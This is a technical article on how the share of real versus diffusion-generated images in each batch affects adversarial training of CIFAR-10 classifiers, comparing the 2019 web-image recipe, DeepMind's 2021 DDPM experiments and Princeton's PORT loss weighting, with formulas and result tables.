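# The Ratio of Real to Diffusion-Generated Images in Adversarial Training Batches

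## How a training batch of real and generated images is made up

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. During training, the computer makes such alterations itself, and the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly. The method needs many images, but CIFAR-10, the dataset on which researchers most often try it, has only 50,000 for training. These are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Since 2021, the most successful versions of the method have added a million or more images generated by a diffusion model.

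A classifier trains in small steps, each on a batch of a few hundred to a couple of thousand images. If each batch were drawn at random from 50,000 real images and a million generated ones, about 95% of its images would be generated on average. Training recipes that add generated images instead reserve a fixed part of every batch, usually 20% to 40%, for real images. This part is called the real share, written α. At α = 0.3, a batch holds three real images for every seven generated ones.

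### The training objective and the score

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to make a loss ℓ small, where the loss measures how far the prediction is from the correct label y. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, puts a maximisation inside that minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

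The inner part searches for the change δ to the image x that most harms the classifier f's performance, and the outer part adjusts f to perform well despite that change. No colour value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each of the 3,072 values in an image can go up or down by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Some experiments instead limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, usually to 128/255.

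Training approximates the inner maximisation with projected gradient descent (PGD), because nobody can solve it exactly for a neural network. PGD starts from a random point within the limit, then repeatedly moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any value that has passed the limit. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) took ten such steps of 2/255 for every CIFAR-10 image in every batch. This inner loop is why adversarial training is so much slower than ordinary training.

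Most of the recipes use a variant of the objective called TRADES:

$$\ell_{\text{TRADES}}(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to penalise any shift in the prediction when the image changes. The number β sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues set it to 5 on CIFAR-10. Only the first term uses a label, which is convenient for generated images because their labels come from a machine and are sometimes wrong.

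Clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation limit. This is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. The standard set of attacks is AutoAttack (AA). *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), used its own sequence, AA+MT, which runs two attacks from AutoAttack and then one called MultiTargeted. The choice makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where the two procedures agreed to within 0.13 percentage points for the paper's five models trained against perturbations of 8/255.

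Nearly all the classifiers are Wide ResNets, a family of image networks named by their depth and width. WRN-28-10 has about 36 million parameters, and WRN-70-16 has about 267 million.

### Where the extra images come from

In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) describe the need for many samples as widely recognised. Having too few leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test set starts to fall partway through training while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed this on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. With the original images alone, robust test accuracy began to fall shortly after the scheduled drop in the learning rate. Adding 500,000 more images eliminated this decline.

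A diffusion model can supply extra training images without any new photographs. It is trained by adding noise to real images, in amounts from slight to total, and teaching a network to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. The two diffusion models most relevant here are the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) of 2020 and EDM, which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2022. Some versions are class-conditional, meaning the user can request a class such as cat or truck, while unconditional versions produce images without a specified class.

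Researchers usually measure a generator's quality by its Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass a set of generated images and a set of real ones through a fixed image-recognition network, then compare the averages and spread of the resulting features. A lower FID means the two sets have more similar features. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues measured an FID of 3.15 for DDPM, and Wang and colleagues measured 1.82 for class-conditional EDM. Gowal and colleagues also tested a crude generator that fits a bell curve to the pixels of each class and produces coloured blurs, which scored 117.62. But, as they point out, a generator that merely reproduced its training images would have a near-perfect FID, though its output would add nothing to a training set that already contains those images.

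### Three steps and one formula

Gowal and colleagues describe a three-step procedure. First, they train the generator and an ordinary classifier, with no adversarial training, on the real images alone. Then the generator produces a large set of images, called the generated pool, and the ordinary classifier gives each one a label, known as a pseudo-label. Finally, they train the robust classifier on the real images and the pool together.

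The generated images for CIFAR-10 came from a DDPM that others had already trained on the same 50,000 real images. It was sampled until there were 100,000 images per class. A WRN-28-10 classifier with 95.68% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set labelled them. If it was equally accurate on generated images, about 43,000 of the million pseudo-labels were wrong, nearly as many as there are real images.

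In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues skipped the labelling by generating images with class-conditional EDM and using the requested class as the label. For a pool of 1 million, they generated 5 million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top fifth of each class. They kept every image for larger pools, so their pools of 1 million and 50 million differ in selection as well as size.

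The pool of generated images is finite because sampling is slow. Wang and colleagues took about 11 hours to generate 5 million images on four A100 graphics processors, and generating them once, before training, takes less computation than making new images for each batch. The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so public rankings list the resulting classifiers among those trained without external data.

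The third step minimises a mixed objective:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\hat y\big)\Big]$$

where ŷ is the pseudo-label. At α = 1 this is plain adversarial training on the original dataset, and at α = 0 the real images drop out (though they have still shaped the generator and the labels). In their CIFAR-10 experiments Gowal and colleagues put the TRADES loss in place of ℓ.

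Each of the two expectations is an average, so the size of the pool does not appear in the formula. Doubling the pool leaves its total weight at 1 − α and halves the weight of each image in it.

The program can apply the weight α by sampling, without multiplying the losses. For each place in the batch, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes a real image if the number is at most α, or a generated one otherwise. Over many batches, the average loss equals the mixed objective. Wang and colleagues fix the proportion within every batch, which gives the same average with less variation between batches. One of the 2021 recipes instead leaves the composition of the batch alone and weights the two losses.

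### The share of the batch and the share of the pool

The proportion of real images in a batch differs from their proportion in the available data. With 50,000 real and 1 million generated images, 4.8% of the data is real, so a batch of 1,024 drawn in that proportion would contain about 49 real images. When α, the fraction of real images in the batch, is 0.3, the batch contains about 307.

The difference amounts to a weight on each real image. Write N<sub>r</sub> for the number of real images and N<sub>g</sub> for the size of the pool. A real image then counts, relative to a generated one,

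$$\frac{\alpha/N_r}{(1-\alpha)/N_g} \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{N_g}{N_r}$$

times as much. For α = 0.3 and a pool of 1 million that is 0.43 × 20, or about 8.6.

In these recipes, an epoch is always 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, rather than one pass through all the training data. Wang and colleagues defined it this way so that a run with generated images takes as long as a run without them. When α, the fraction of real images, is 0.3, each epoch contains 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. Over 400 epochs, this adds up to 6 million real images and 14 million generated ones, so the classifier trains on each of the 50,000 real images 120 times and each of the 1 million generated images 14 times.

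Wang and colleagues lowered α to 0.2 for their largest pool, 50 million generated images, and trained their bigger network for 2,000 epochs. Training then uses each real image 400 times and each generated image 1.6 times on average, a ratio of 250 to 1. If the draws are independent, about a fifth of the generated images are never used.

| Generated pool | Real share (α) | Epochs | Uses of each real image | Uses of each generated image | Weight of a real image |
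|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.048 (in proportion) | 400 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 16 | 5 |
| 1 million | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 14 | 8.6 |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 million | 0.2 | 2,000 | 400 | 1.6 | 250 |

With the pool and training time fixed, changing α mostly changes how often each real image is used. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the uses of each real image from 80 to 200 and reduces the uses of each generated image from 16 to 10. Changing the pool size at a fixed α affects only how often each generated image is used. Comparing values of α across pools of different sizes can therefore mislead, because the same α can give real images very different weights relative to generated ones. At α = 0.2, each real image is used 5 times as often as each generated image with a pool of one million generated images, and 250 times as often with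 a pool of fifty million.

These counts are slightly idealised. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 of the 50,000 real images to check progress during training, so each remaining image is used about 2% more often. The pixels also vary between uses, because the standard procedure pads the image, crops it back to size at a random position and flips it left to right half the time. Four pixels of padding allow 81 positions, and so 162 versions of each photograph. PGD then computes a new perturbation for whichever version comes up. A real image used 120 times cannot have appeared in every version, while one used 400 times must have repeated some, though with a different perturbation because the classifier has changed in the meantime.

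The names and numbers for this setting also vary across papers and code. Wang and colleagues call α the "original-to-generated ratio", but their 0.3 is the fraction of the batch that is real. A ratio of 0.3 real images to each generated one would make the real share only 23%. Other papers and programs give the generated fraction, which is 0.7 for the same batch. In the code repository *adversarial robustness pytorch*, a reimplementation of the DeepMind experiments, the setting is named "unsup-fraction", for the unsupervised part of the batch, meaning the images without original labels. Wang and colleagues also use α for the step size of PGD.

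### The half-and-half batches of 2019

Adversarial training batches contained a fixed share of added images before diffusion models were used to generate those images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added 500,000 images from the web to CIFAR-10 and used batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 web images.

Carmon and colleagues' argument for adding unlabelled images began with a toy problem. Two classes of points lie around opposite centres in a space of d dimensions, with enough noise to make them hard to tell apart. Schmidt and colleagues had already shown that if n₀ labelled points are enough to learn a classifier that does clearly better than chance, a classifier with any useful robustness needs more points by a factor of roughly ε²√(d/n₀), which grows with the dimension. Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional points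 need no labels. A classifier trained on the n₀ labelled points can guess labels for the rest, and a second classifier can learn from those guesses. The guesses only have to be right more often than wrong, because averaging over enough points cancels the noise and leaves the true direction between the centres.

The proof assumes that the extra points come from the same source as the labelled ones. The same paper shows that robustness is still possible when some of the extra points are irrelevant, meaning pure noise with no class, but the pool of extra points must grow with the inverse square of the relevant fraction. If half the pool is irrelevant, it must be four times as large.

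The experiment used images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from search engines, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most images in the collection belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise those classes plus an eleventh, "not CIFAR-10". They removed near-copies of the test images and, for each class, kept the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to it most confidently. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer were misclassified. A separate WRN-28-10, 96.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set, then supplied the pseudo-labels.

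Their objective does not contain α. It adds up the robust loss over all the real images, and then over all the web images multiplied by a weight w:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{50{,}000} \ell_{\text{robust}}(x_i,y_i) \;+\; w\sum_{j=1}^{500{,}000} \ell_{\text{robust}}(\tilde x_j,\hat y_j)$$

They included w so that labelled data could count for more, since it may be more relevant to the task and usually has more accurate labels. In the appendix on training details, they say they set w "implicitly" to 0.1 by filling each batch with equal parts labelled and web images. At that value, the 500,000 web images carry the same total weight as the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so α is 0.5 and each CIFAR-10 image counts ten times as much as a web image. A batch of 256 drawn in proportion to the data would have had about 23 CIFAR-10 images, but they used 128.

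They doubled the usual batch of 128 to speed up training and filled the second 128 places with web images. Nothing suggests that they carefully tuned the share of one half. They composed the batches for the eleven-class selection model in the same way. They did try other values of w for a rival method, an adaptation of virtual adversarial training that encourages stable predictions on the web images without using labels for them, and saw no noticeable improvement.

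The gain from the extra images was still large. Against the strongest attack tried at a perturbation size of 8/255, the WRN-28-10 trained with web images reached 62.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% clean accuracy. The same network trained without them, and stopped at its best point to avoid overfitting, reached 54.1% and 84.5%. These attacks were weaker than AutoAttack, so the robust figures are not comparable with later ones. Using true labels instead of pseudo-labels made little difference. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% at the smaller perturbation size of 4/255, and true labels added only 0.4 points more.

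In their test of smaller pools, 100,000 web images gave about half the gain of 500,000. With 40,000, the classifier did worse than the published TRADES model, which had used no extra data. They suspected that their training settings, which they had kept the same for every pool size, did not suit so small a pool. If those settings included the half-and-half batch, each of the 40,000 web images was used about 125 times and each CIFAR-10 image about 100 times, so each doubtful image had more weight than each good one. With the pool of 500,000, each web image was used about 10 times, compared with 100 for each CIFAR-10 image.

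Later recipes kept the batch structure but replaced the web images with synthetic ones. In *adversarial robustness pytorch*, the same "unsup-fraction" setting controls the mix whether the user adds Carmon and colleagues' web images or DeepMind's synthetic ones. There were two reasons to want a replacement. DeepMind's best WRN-70-16 of 2020 had reached 65.87% robust accuracy with added images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but 57.14% with CIFAR-10 alone. The collection's curators had also withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures and derogatory category names.

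## DeepMind's 2021 CIFAR-10 experiments with DDPM and weaker generators

In 2021 a team at DeepMind followed Carmon and colleagues' procedure, using generated images instead of web images, and tuned the share of real images in each training batch. Rebuffi and colleagues published the first account in March. The team later split it into two conference papers. The one on generated images, by Gowal and colleagues, appeared in October and added another generator and a much larger pool of generated images. The main CIFAR-10 results in the March and October papers agree to the second decimal place, so the two papers effectively report the same experiments.

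### The set-up

The team compared five sources of extra images, all of which learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. DDPM is the diffusion model. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another classifies them as real or generated. VDVAE, a very deep variational autoencoder, learns to turn images into codes and back, and makes new images from random codes. The fifth source is the bell-curve generator, which produces coloured blurs. StyleGAN2 appears only in the October paper. The team downloaded trained versions of DDPM, StyleGAN2 and VDVAE, and trained BigGAN themselves. Each source supplied 1 million images, 100,000 per class.

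For each source, they trained WRN-28-10 classifiers at values of α from 0 to 1, using the TRADES loss, ten PGD steps per image and batches of 1,024. They trained two networks per setting, kept the one that did better on 1,024 held-out images against a 40-step PGD attack, and tested it with AA+MT. Training one WRN-28-10 took 2.5 hours on 32 Google TPUv3 cores, and a WRN-70-16 took 6 hours.

The network they tested was a running average of the weights from recent training steps. After each step, the program updates the average θ′ from the current weights θ:

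$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Runs with extra images used τ = 0.995, so the weight average mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady late in training, which good extra images make possible.

To measure the variation between runs, the team trained ten WRN-28-10 networks on real images alone. Their robust accuracy was 54.44%, with a spread of 0.39 points, and this is the baseline for every gain below. Rebuffi and colleagues report that the runs without extra images used batches of 512, a learning rate that dropped tenfold two-thirds of the way through, and a longer weight average. The runs with extra images used batches of 1,024 and a learning rate that declined smoothly to zero. These differences could account for part of each gain, though the team had tuned the real-only recipe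 in earlier work and it was the best available at the time.

The two papers also differ on how the main DDPM networks were trained. Rebuffi and colleagues report training for 800 epochs, and Gowal and colleagues report 400, or about 19,000 steps. Rebuffi and colleagues describe a pool of the million images that an ordinary classifier scored highest out of 5 million, with an FID of 6.84. Gowal and colleagues describe a DDPM pool without this filter, with an FID of 3.15. Yet both papers report 60.73% robust and 85.97% clean accuracy for the WRN-28-10, and 63.58% and 86.94% for the WRN-70-16. Separately trained networks would be very unlikely to match on all four numbers, so the two papers are probably describing the same networks.

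At α = 0.3, training for 800 epochs would use each real image 240 times and each generated image 28 times, twice as often as training for 400 epochs. The example command in Rahul Rade's code sets 400 epochs, which gives the shorter length some outside support. In the slides for their conference talk, Gowal and colleagues credit Rade with reproducing the work in PyTorch.

### DDPM images alone and in a mixture

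The WRN-28-10 reached 54.44% robust accuracy when trained on real images only, 58.43% on a million DDPM images only, and 60.73% on the best mixture of the two. The mixture therefore beat real images alone by 6.29 points and DDPM images alone by 2.30. Both differences are several times the spread between repeated runs.

Training on generated images alone beat training on real ones by 4 points, even though the generator had learned only from those real images. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to quantity, since DDPM can produce many more good and varied images than the 50,000 in the original dataset. A classifier that trains on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times runs into robust overfitting, and a million imperfect images delay it. Because the two pools differ so much in size, the result does not show that a single DDPM image is more useful for training than a real one.

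The text of the March and October papers does not give the α at which robust accuracy peaks for DDPM. *Doing More with Less* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), an intermediate workshop version, labels each generator's peak with its robust accuracy but not its α. Rebuffi and colleagues tuned the share of real images for each generator on held-out images, and say that they used 0.3 "unless stated otherwise". Rade's example command also makes 70% of the batch generated. The 60.73% result therefore very probably used a share of 0.3. Neither paper gives numbers showing how much lower robust accuracy would have been at 0.2 or 0.4.

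The larger network, a WRN-70-16, gained about as much, with robust accuracy rising from 57.14% with real images alone to 63.58% with DDPM images added. When attacks were limited by the overall size of the change (128/255), the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy rose from 72.56% to 77.37%. Accuracy on unmodified images also improved, from 84.32% to 85.97% for the WRN-28-10 at the usual 8/255.

The pseudo-labels did not have to be very accurate. Gowal and colleagues relabelled the DDPM pool with ordinary classifiers of lower accuracy, the weakest of which scored only 74.47% on the CIFAR-10 test set. A WRN-28-10 trained with that classifier's labels still reached 58.15%, and a WRN-70-16 reached 59.83%. They do not give α for this test, so it is hard to tell how much the less accurate labels hurt performance. The drop was about 2.6 points if the batches included real images at the best share, and only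 0.3 if they were entirely generated.

CutMix makes new training images by pasting a rectangle from one real image onto another, so it needs no generator. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 57.50%, about half the gain from DDPM images. Adding CutMix to DDPM images left the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy at 60.73% but increased its clean accuracy to 87.33%. For the larger WRN-70-16, the combination raised robust accuracy from 63.58% to 64.20%. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that a network needs enough capacity to benefit from both.

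### Blurry images from a Gaussian fit

Gowal and colleagues used the bell-curve generator to test why extra images help. The usual ways of altering real images, such as blending two of them, had mostly failed to improve adversarial training, and the researchers suspected that the altered images stayed too close to the originals. They hypothesised that useful extra images must be diverse and must complement the training set, meaning they come from roughly the same distribution without duplicating its images. If so, even poor images might help, provided they were varied enough.

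To make such images, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images in each class from 3,072 colour values to 200 coordinates by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. They computed the mean and covariance of these coordinates, drew random points from the matching Gaussian distribution, and converted the points back into images. The results have roughly the colours and large shapes of the class, but no recognisable objects. The ordinary classifier then labelled them, as it did the DDPM images.

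These blurry images improved robust accuracy at every tested share of real images between 50% and 90%. Accuracy was highest with 80% real images, at 55.37%, a gain of 0.93 points. Gowal and colleagues compare this gain to those from weight averaging or the TRADES loss. When less than 50% of the images were real, the blurry images lowered robust accuracy, as the researchers had expected for a network of limited capacity.

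The gain of 0.93 is a little more than twice the spread between repeated real-only runs. It is also the best result in a sweep, and picking the best result tends to overstate the gain. It would be weak evidence on its own, but all the shares from 50% to 90% beat the baseline, which makes it more convincing.

When 80% of each batch is real, a batch of 1,024 contains about 205 blurs. Over 400 epochs, the classifier trains on each real image 320 times and on each blur only 4 times, a ratio of 80 to 1. The ratio of real to generated images at α = 0.3, also counted per image, is 8.6 to 1.

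### VDVAE, BigGAN and StyleGAN2

Every generator improved robust accuracy at its best mix of real and generated images, but by very different amounts. The FIDs below are for the image pools Gowal and colleagues describe.

| Source of 1 million images | FID | Best robust accuracy | Gain over real images only | Best real share (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% | +0.93 | 0.8 |
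| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | +1.07 | not stated |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | +1.55 | not stated |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | +3.73 | not stated |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% | +6.29 | 0.3 (inferred from the default) |

For the three generators without a stated best share, the October paper gives only plotted curves and notes that the best mixing factor differs between generators. Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off in which more real images bring the batch closer to the true data but make it less complementary to the training set.

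The gains do not track FID closely. VDVAE has a lower FID than the Gaussian fit, 26 against 118, but its gain was only 0.14 points larger, which is well within the noise. BigGAN's gain was another half a point larger. Most of the improvement came with the two generators whose FID is below 4. CutMix, which uses no generator, gained 3.06 points, more than the Gaussian fit, VDVAE or BigGAN.

The VDVAE and BigGAN results also depend on a filter. For these two, the team generated 5 million images and kept the 100,000 per class that the ordinary classifier scored highest. This lowered VDVAE's FID from 36.88 to 26.44, presumably by removing its worst failures. But it raised BigGAN's from 11.07 to 13.78, because keeping only the highest-scoring images also removes some of the variety. The team did not report training results for unfiltered BigGAN images.

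Rebuffi and colleagues tuned the ratio of real to generated images separately for DDPM, BigGAN and VDVAE, and tracked robust accuracy during training. Only DDPM images prevented robust overfitting, which is the main purpose of adding data. BigGAN and VDVAE images raised the best robust accuracy slightly, but robust accuracy still declined after the learning rate dropped, as it does with real images alone.

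StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy the most, by up to 3.45 points over the sweep, although they were clearly behind DDPM images for robustness. DDPM images raised clean accuracy by up to 2.05 points and BigGAN images by up to 1.27, while VDVAE images did not raise it at all. Clean and robust accuracy also seem to peak at different shares. The DDPM network with the best robust accuracy had a clean accuracy 1.65 points above the real-only network, less than the 2.05-point gain at another share.

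### Measuring complementarity and coverage

FID alone does not show how much a generator's images overlap with the training or test images, so Rebuffi and colleagues added a test based on nearest neighbours. Gowal and colleagues added a measure of coverage and applied the test to StyleGAN2, which has a better FID than DDPM but gave lower robust accuracy. Their version uses 10,000 images from a generator's pool, 10,000 from the CIFAR-10 training set and all 10,000 in the test set. The Inception network, which FID also uses, turns each image into a list of features, and principal component analysis reduces the list to 100 numbers. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their reduced lists.

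To measure complementarity, the program finds each generated image's closest neighbour among all the other images and records whether it is a training image, a test image or another generated image. If the generator sampled perfectly from the true distribution, about a third of these neighbours would come from each group. With a generator that had memorised the training set, every neighbour would be a training image.

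To measure coverage, the program finds the closest training image and the closest test image to each generated image, then counts the distinct matches in each set. A generator that makes only a few kinds of picture repeatedly matches the same images and scores low. For comparison, the training sample of real images covers 52.27% of the test set. Much higher coverage of the training set would suggest memorisation.

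| Images | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is from the same source | Training images covered | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.36% | 12.24% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 34.20% | 33.76% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 38.86% | 39.06% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 50.16% | 48.29% |
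| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.07% | 49.10% |
| Blends of two real images (mixup) | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 90.43% | 45.61% |

Mixup, which blends pairs of real images, has the problem that the team suspected, with nine in ten blends closest to a training image. Almost all of the Gaussian blurs are closest to other blurs, since they look so little like photographs. BigGAN and VDVAE images also cluster among themselves, which could mean that they are unrealistic or too alike.

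Gowal and colleagues read the StyleGAN2 row as a sign of slight memorisation, because StyleGAN2 images are closest to training images a little more often than to test images. The gap is 0.91 percentage points, or 91 images out of 10,000, and a gap that large would often arise by chance. The coverage figures are better evidence of memorisation. StyleGAN2 covers 50.16% of the training images and 48.29% of the test images, whereas DDPM covers the two almost equally. StyleGAN2 images are also closest to one another 3 percentage points more often than DDPM images are, which suggests less variety.

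These differences are about three percentage points at most, and the result depends on how distance is measured. When the team repeated the test with features from another network, VGG, 31.20% of DDPM images were closest to a training image and 26.39% to a test image. By the same reasoning, DDPM would look more prone to memorising than StyleGAN2 did with the Inception features. The team did not repeat the test for StyleGAN2, so the two models can't be compared directly using VGG features. They advise taking the numbers "with a grain of salt".

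Coverage of the test set ranks the five generators in the same order as robust accuracy, which FID does not. But it fails for altered real images. AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image alterations, covers 45.67% of the test images, more than BigGAN, yet Rebuffi and colleagues found that it lowered robust accuracy. CutMix covers almost as much, 45.63%, and raised robust accuracy by 3 points. The nearest-neighbour test is good at exposing generators that copy or repeat themselves, but it is a poor guide to how many points of robust accuracy a set of images will add, and so to what share of the batch they should fill.

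### Larger pools

Gowal and colleagues also trained networks on generated images alone, using between 1,000 and 1 million of them. The real-to-generated ratio α plays no role in this setup, so any shortfall must come from the images, their labels or their number. More images generally helped with both generators, DDPM and BigGAN. Networks trained on 1 million DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Those trained on 1 million BigGAN images reached 43.34%, 11 points lower than networks trained on the 50,000 real images.

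They then tested each network on 10,000 separate images from the generator that had supplied its training pool. The DDPM-trained network scored about 64% on DDPM images, 5.74 points better than on real ones. The BigGAN-trained network scored about 95% on BigGAN images, 51.61 points better than on real ones. Evidently, BigGAN images are very easy to classify robustly, and training on them transfers badly to photographs. Gowal and colleagues suggest low diversity as the reason. The filter may have worsened the problem, since it kept the images that were easiest for the ordinary classifier.

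In these runs, adding real images helped much more with BigGAN, the weaker generator, than with DDPM. The best mixture of real and BigGAN images reached 55.99%, which is 12.65 points above BigGAN images alone. The corresponding gain for DDPM was 2.30 points.

For their best result, the team increased the DDPM pool to 100 million images and the training length to 2,000 epochs.

| Network | Real images only | 1 million DDPM images | 100 million DDPM images, 2,000 epochs |
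|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | not reported | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

The ResNet-18, by far the smallest of the three networks, was more robust than a WRN-70-16 trained only on real images. The two larger networks each gained about 2.5 points over the runs with 1 million images. Because the pool and the training length grew together, it is impossible to tell from these results how much of that gain came from the additional images. Training five times as long on the original 1 million images might have produced part of the gain.

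The larger pool of 100 million DDPM images, with longer training, matched the results from 500,000 web images. Using that many images from 80 Million Tiny Images, Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 63.05% with a WRN-28-10 and 65.88% with a WRN-70-16. Adding CutMix raised the WRN-70-16 result to 66.56%, which kept web images slightly ahead.

Gowal and colleagues do not state the share of real images used in the 100-million-image run. The README in *deepmind adversarial robustness*, a copy of DeepMind's released code, lists the networks from that run without giving their α, and links only to pools of 1 million images.

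Enlarging the pool beyond 100 million images could have changed very little without even longer training. Over 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, the classifier processed 100 million images, counting repeats, so even without any real images it would have trained on each generated image only once on average. If the team kept α at 0.3, it trained on each real image 600 times and drew from the pool 70 million times. With random draws, about half of the generated images would never have entered a batch.

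## Princeton's 2021 recipe with equal batches and a weighted loss

In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), a team from Princeton and Purdue universities, filled half of every batch with real images and half with generated ones, then adjusted how much each half counted in the loss. DeepMind reached a similar mixture around the same time by tuning the share of real images in each batch. Sehwag and colleagues released their paper in April 2021 and presented it at the ICLR conference a year later (Sehwag and colleagues, 2022). They call the recipe PORT, from "proxy distributions in robust training". A proxy distribution is any approximation of the source of the real images, such as a diffusion model.

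PORT minimises the same mixed objective as the DeepMind recipe, but with a loss weight γ in place of α. The real images' average loss is multiplied by γ and the generated images' by 1 − γ. In the paper's formula, the loss is the cross-entropy on a PGD-altered image, without the TRADES penalty. Real images make up 50% of the batch, but the team set γ to 0.4, which gives them 40% of the loss weight.

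### Loss weight and batch share

A batch with 40% real images and an unweighted loss has the same average gradient as a half-and-half batch whose loss is weighted 0.4 for real images and 0.6 for generated ones. Training uses the gradient to update the classifier's parameters, but each batch gives only a noisy estimate of it, and the two methods differ in how noisy that estimate is.

Suppose that the gradient from a single image varies around the average for its source with variance σ², and that this variance is the same for real and generated images. In a batch of B images with a fixed real share α, every image counts equally, and the variance of the batch gradient is σ²/B. In a half-and-half batch with loss weights, each half has B/2 images, so the variance is

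$$\gamma^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{B/2} + (1-\gamma)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{B/2} \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,\big[1 + (1-2\gamma)^2\big]$$

At γ = 0.4 the factor in brackets is 1.04, so the weighted batch has 4% more variance than a batch of 40% real and 60% generated images. At γ = 0.2 the factor is 1.36, and the weighted batch would need 36% more images to match the precision of a batch with 20% real images, because half the images put through PGD are real but carry only a fifth of the weight in the loss. The extra variance is smaller if real images give noisier gradients than generated ones. At γ = 0.4 an equal split would be optimal if the gradients' standard deviation were 1.5 times as large for real images as for generated ones.

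The PORT team added 128 generated images to the usual 128 real ones in each batch and ran as many steps as in ordinary adversarial training. Each step therefore takes twice as much computation, as it did for Carmon and colleagues in 2019, but the gradient's variance is 0.52 times what it would be with a batch of 128. Wang and colleagues' later recipe avoids the extra computation by keeping the total batch size fixed.

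Changing γ also doesn't affect how often each image is used. Whether γ is 0.1 or 0.9, the classifier trains on each real image 200 times over PORT's 200 epochs, and on about 10 million draws from the generated pool. If the pool has 10 million images, each is used once on average. Raising α, by contrast, increases how often each real image is used.

### The search for the loss weight

The team trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of ten values of γ between 0 and 1, with DDPM images as the generated half of each batch. Both clean and robust accuracy peaked at γ = 0.4. They published the CIFAR-10 results as a plot, without the individual numbers.

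The appendix of *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* does give numbers for a second search, on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. The generated images came from an improved, class-conditional version of DDPM. The last column below shows the result of the variance formula above for each setting.

| Weight on real images (γ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient variance relative to a batch mixed in that proportion |
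|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60.6% | 27.6% | 1.49 |
| 0.40 | 64.7% | 27.7% | 1.04 |
| 0.50 | 64.5% | 26.4% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 62.2% | 23.7% | 1.25 |
| 0.90 | 59.8% | 21.9% | 1.64 |

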